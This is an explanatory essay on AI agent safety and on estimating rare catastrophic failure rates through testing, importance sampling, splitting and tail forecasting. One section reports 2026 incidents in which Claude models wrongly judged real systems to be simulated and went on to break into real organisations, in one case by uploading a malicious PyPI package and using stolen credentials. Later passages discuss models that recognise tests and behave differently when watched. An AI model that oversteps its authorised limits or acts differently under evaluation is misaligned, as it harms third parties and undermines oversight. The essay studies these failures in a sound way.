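Having the agent ask a person for help still seems, in principle, the most convincing way to handle unlisted harms. It requires only that the person acts safely when asked and that the agent can tell when to ask, so it can work without a complete list of harms or an exact trusted policy.

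### Models that were told they were in a simulation

Claude models made serious mistakes about when to ask in several incidents that their developer, Anthropic, disclosed in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, describes tests in which the models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them, and in six of 141,006 runs a model broke into a real organisation's systems. A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

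In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so it was available, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.

None of this was a catastrophe, meaning permanent and very large harm, but it shows how a list can fail even when the harm is obvious. Anyone listing the dangers of such a test would include breaking into a stranger's computer. The designers did not account for it because they thought the models couldn't reach one, and the prompts set no limits on where the models could search. A shield based on the same assumptions would not have been designed to block a connection to a real company.

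Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It revised this view in a fuller assessment in September, which found that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems were real and had been recklessly willing to continue. Early in the PyPI run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

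This is a problem for any agent that decides for itself when to ask. The outputs contained evidence that something was unfamiliar, and separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise real systems when they saw those outputs without the preceding reasoning. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident because it would have accepted that reasoning too. Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A check on familiarity should therefore probably examine the situation directly rather than rely on the agent's account of it.

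As Anthropic says, better isolation would have prevented these incidents, but it would not prevent every case of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions. None of Anthropic's own pre-release tests had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was simulated or real. The company has since added such a test, and in a simulated version of the PyPI case Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic expects that its tests still have other gaps.

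## Whether a very small probability can be checked

A limit of one rupture in a million episodes is only as useful as the evidence that the trained policy meets it. Defenders of numerical limits and defenders of shields disagree about whether anyone can get that evidence.

### Counting clean episodes

The simplest evidence is a run of episodes without a rupture. If a policy ruptures a tank with probability p in each episode, independently of the others, it completes n episodes without a rupture with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n clean episodes, designers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

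$$p\ \le\ \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the risk of a catastrophe is below one in a million per episode requires about three million episodes without one. If each shift is one episode, a single plant running three shifts a day would need about 2,700 years.

A policy that only just meets the limit will probably fail this test. If its true rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 5% chance of completing three million episodes without a rupture. A policy ten times safer has a 74% chance. Designers can plan a test that allows one rupture, but that test needs about 4.7 million episodes.

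| Risk per episode | Clean episodes needed to show it | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a million episodes | Expected catastrophes in a billion episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 0.0001% | 0.001 |

Whether a one-in-a-million chance of failure is acceptable depends on how often the system runs. A single plant runs about 33,000 shifts in 30 years, so a one-in-a-million chance of a rupture per shift gives it a 3% chance of a rupture over that period. Language models run far more often. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would then occur about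 2,500 times a day.

A test also has to be much larger than the deployment it is meant to cover. To keep the chance of any catastrophe in n episodes below 1%, the risk per episode must be below about 0.01/n, and showing that takes 300n test episodes without a catastrophe.

Training has the same difficulty as testing. If a rupture occurs in one in a million episodes, a training run of 10,000 episodes has only a 1% chance of including one to learn from. Each update also produces a new policy, so the old policy's episodes without a rupture are not direct evidence about the new one.

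Capping the maximum ratio lets some of the evidence about the trusted policy apply to a new one. If the trusted policy has completed 30 million episodes without a rupture, perhaps recorded across many plants, its risk is below about one in ten million per episode. A new policy with a maximum ratio of 10 then has a risk below about one in a million. A KL limit of 0.1 nats gives a much weaker guarantee, because it allows the new policy to cause a rupture in about one in 100 episodes even if the trusted policy's rate is one in ten million.

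### A million years of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before they used reinforcement learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), two NASA researchers examined software whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most about one in a billion. A program at that limit would fail about once every ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

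They then considered two ways to avoid so much testing. One was to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In one experiment, the rate fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 failures per input over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 bug fixes, but finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

The other was redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But the versions may share mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 separately written versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli give an example in which versions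 would fail together once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent, but actually do so once in ten million hours. Testing the system for a hundred years would probably not reveal the difference.

The same objection applies to layers of AI safeguards. Two monitors that each miss one dangerous action in a thousand would together miss one in a million if their errors were independent. If both monitors were trained on similar data, they may miss the same actions, and their combined miss rate could be as high as one in a thousand.

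Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that science can justify only relatively modest claims of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is a little more hopeful, arguing that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though measuring it is unlikely to be practical in every case.

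Testers can sometimes check a very small probability by running tests much faster than the system runs in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days. They set such cases aside because flight software receives ten or more inputs a second. A plant controller may be easier to test this way. If a simulator runs a whole shift in one second, 1,000 copies of it complete three million shifts in 50 minutes. That makes a probability of one in a million per shift easy to check, but the result applies only to the simulated tank.

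### Searching for failures

Testers can save effort by concentrating on the situations most likely to make an agent fail. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict from the starting conditions whether an agent would fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned mainly from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often.

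The tests used a simulated car, which fails if it hits a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which fails if it falls over. The humanoid had trained for nearly 300,000 episodes and failed about once in 110,000 episodes. To find a failure, the method drew many possible starts and ran the agent from the one that looked most dangerous. To estimate the failure rate, it chose dangerous starts more often and gave their results proportionally less weight. The table gives the number of episodes each task took. "Estimate" means coming within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

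| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Car: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Car: estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, finding a failure became thousands of times more efficient, but estimating the failure rate became only 34 times more efficient. The rate is harder to estimate because the estimate has to cover all the ways the agent can fail, while a single bad start is enough to show that it can.

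The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to those of the final agent. This is plausible for a humanoid that loses its balance from awkward positions, but less so for a failure that only a capable agent can cause, such as one that takes a long sequence of skilled actions. The tester also controls only the starting state of an episode. If the plant's controller opens the wrong valve at random in one episode in a million, regardless of the starting state, choosing different starting states won't make the rupture easier to find.

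### Making the failure common on purpose

Importance sampling, which Uesato and colleagues applied to starting conditions, also works on the agent's own random choices. The tester runs a modified policy Q that fails often, then corrects for the change:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,F(x_i),$$

where P is the original policy's distribution over episodes, and F is 1 if episode x_i ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

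Suppose opening the wrong valve always ruptures the tank, and the original controller opens it in one episode in a million while the modified controller opens it in half of all episodes. Each rupture then has a weight of two in a million. About 500 ruptures in 1,000 simulated episodes give an estimate of one in a million, with an error of about 3%. Ordinary testing would need a billion episodes for the same accuracy.

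The estimate is correct on average over many tests for any Q that gives every possible failure some probability, but designers usually run only one test, and its result can be far off. Suppose the original controller also ruptures the tank by a second route, unknown to the tester, in one episode in 100,000. The modified controller takes that route in only one episode in 200,000. In 99.5% of tests with 1,000 episodes, the second route never appears, and the estimate is about one in a million when the true rate is eleven in a million. In the other 0.5%, a single rupture with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about one in 500.

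Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer. They first showed how much can be missed by testing only one response to each request. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

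Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model, by shifting its internal activations away from refusal, to estimate these probabilities with fewer samples. Estimates from its answers, suitably weighted, matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 samples could be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm probabilities much smaller than that. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harm. They acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that the judge misses.

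Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much smaller probabilities. They retrained a copy of the model to make a rare event common, and used a KL penalty to discourage the copy from concentrating on one easy way of producing the event. Most of their tests estimated the probability that a particular token appears in the output. This event is harmless, but its true probability can be calculated from the model's predictions even if the token never appears. For probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with retraining included. With 128 samples per estimate from the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

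A factor of 16 is a good result for events this rare, since ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion runs to measure a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%. But the retraining needs a signal that rises along every important route to the failure. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding any delete command for an agent that might gain elevated permissions and delete important data, since the failure requires one. If the signal misses a route, retraining can make the copy less likely to take that route, as with the second route at the plant. Yang and colleagues say that the weights in a sample "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

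### Reaching a failure in stages

Another approach, called splitting, divides one rare event into several more common ones. Suppose pressure passes 25 bar in one episode in 100, one in 100 of those episodes goes on to pass 30 bar, and one in 100 of those reaches 40 bar, where the tank bursts. The probability of a rupture is the product of the three, one in a million. A tester can save the simulator's state whenever pressure passes a level and start many new runs from there. With 10,000 runs per stage, the overall error is about 17%. Ordinary testing would need more than 30 million episodes to get the same error.

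Liu, Didier and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful response using a language model's partly written drafts. At intervals, their method groups the drafts by how likely they seem to become harmful, copies some and drops others, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The model itself writes all the text, so no one has to train an unsafe version. They prove that the estimate is correct on average however the method groups the drafts. A poor grouping makes the estimate less precise, and a single test can then miss a failure, as can happen with importance sampling.

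Splitting works only if something measurable changes on the way to the failure. In the five-state plant, running hot in state 2 leads to state 3 one time in a million, with no intermediate step. A tester who splits the run at state 2 would still need about a million attempts to see the plant enter state 3.

### Estimating a failure without an example

Importance sampling and splitting usually have to produce at least one failure before they give an estimate above zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe a case where producing one is infeasible but the probability is still easy to estimate. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of how often that string occurs.

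They tried a similar idea on small language models, estimating how often a random input would make a given token the model's top choice. Their method splits the model's final internal activation into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to estimate probabilities down to one in a billion. But the method assumes that the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities may not be. Importance sampling generally did better in their tests, and both methods did better than ordinary sampling.

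*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) combines splitting with a distribution fitted to the model's activations. Parulekar and Liu found that searching through inputs often turned up no examples of the rarest events, and so gave an estimate of zero. Their method avoids most of these failures, but its accuracy depends on how well the fitted distribution describes the tail.

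The best method depended on how errors were penalized. Their method often did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. Wu and Hilton's tended to overestimate, and could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Penalizing underestimates more seems right for catastrophes, since overestimating the risk means losing some production, while underestimating it could mean losing a tank.

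### Forecasting from the worst queries

Language model developers also need to know about queries that users have not yet sent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from the worst few queries in a small test. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model responds with a given harmful behaviour. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, where the score is ψ = −ln(−ln p):

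$$\ln \Pr(\psi>x)\ \approx\ ax+b.$$

This means that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%.

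Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the sampled queries instead of the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time.

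This method is useful for a developer who wants to know whether a weakness will get worse at scale. It assumes that the worst query in a billion continues the pattern of the worst in a thousand, just as extreme-value fitting assumes that a rupture is a larger version of a spill. If one secret phrase makes a model misbehave every time and every other query is harmless, a test without the phrase provides no evidence of the misbehaviour. The experiments covered deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, but Butler and Finelli warn that accuracy at moderate failure rates gives little reason to expect accuracy at very low ones.

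A very small probability of a harmful answer to one wording of a request is weak evidence that the probability is also small for other wordings. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword their requests in 25 ways, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from an estimated five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

### When tests differ from deployment

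Every method so far assumes that test episodes resemble real ones, or differ in ways the tester can correct for. If no real situation is more than K times as likely in deployment as in testing, and the agent behaves the same way in both, the deployed risk is at most K times the tested risk. If K is 1,000, showing that the deployed risk is below one in a million takes three billion clean tests. If some real situation never appears in testing, K is infinite and the tests put no useful limit on the deployed risk.

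An agent that can tell a test from real use may also behave differently in the two. Wu and Hilton discuss this as a particularly hard case and suggest testing the model on a very broad distribution of inputs, where anything it could meet in deployment has at least a tiny probability, then estimating how often it would do something catastrophic. This would require estimating extremely small probabilities.

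Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer who counted only these mentions would miss most of the model's awareness of being tested.

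Evidence that a model suspects it is being tested doesn't show that it behaves better as a result. Hobbhahn (2025) gives more direct evidence in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*: reducing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness decreased it. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and act differently once deployed. Models can also wrongly believe that a real situation is simulated, as in the 2026 incidents, when Claude models made this mistake about real systems and acted recklessly.

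Suppose an agent always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises a random 80% of tests. Only a fifth of the clean episodes are informative, so designers need 15 million instead of three million, which is much more testing but still possible. In practice, recognition is unlikely to be random. Tests that give the agent a chance to do something catastrophic may be especially easy to recognise, and if it recognises all of them, no number of clean episodes is enough.

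### What a proof needs instead

A shield can be built without a sample of failures, because its calculation doesn't use the probability of each move. Tests also don't have to resemble deployment, as long as the real plant does only what the model allows.

The remaining doubt is whether the model is correct, and counting trials can't remove it. Suppose the engineers believe that venting in state 2 always lowers the pressure. To show by observation alone that it fails less than once in a million times, they would need to see it work three million times without a failure. They would have to do the same for every other state and action that the shield relies on.

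But engineers have evidence besides counting failures, such as the width of a pipe, which limits how fast gas can enter a tank. Butler and Finelli accept that the case for formal verification at very low failure rates must rest on extrapolation or reasoning without experiments. This is a serious objection if the goal is a measured failure rate, but less serious for a plant with well-understood physics. It is much more serious for a language model agent on the internet, where nobody can list everything that might happen. Testing is still useful in both cases. Uesato and colleagues suggest searching for failures to check whether a safety method's assumptions hold, and a single counterexample is enough to show that a model of the system is wrong.

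A known risk also accumulates over episodes in a way that doubt about a model does not. A policy that ruptures a tank once in a million episodes will cause about 1,000 ruptures in a billion episodes. If engineers instead use a shield that rules out ruptures when its model is correct, and they are 99% confident in the model, they should be 99% confident that no ruptures will occur in those billion episodes. The 99% is a judgement that nobody can measure, and any error in the model would be present at every plant that uses it.
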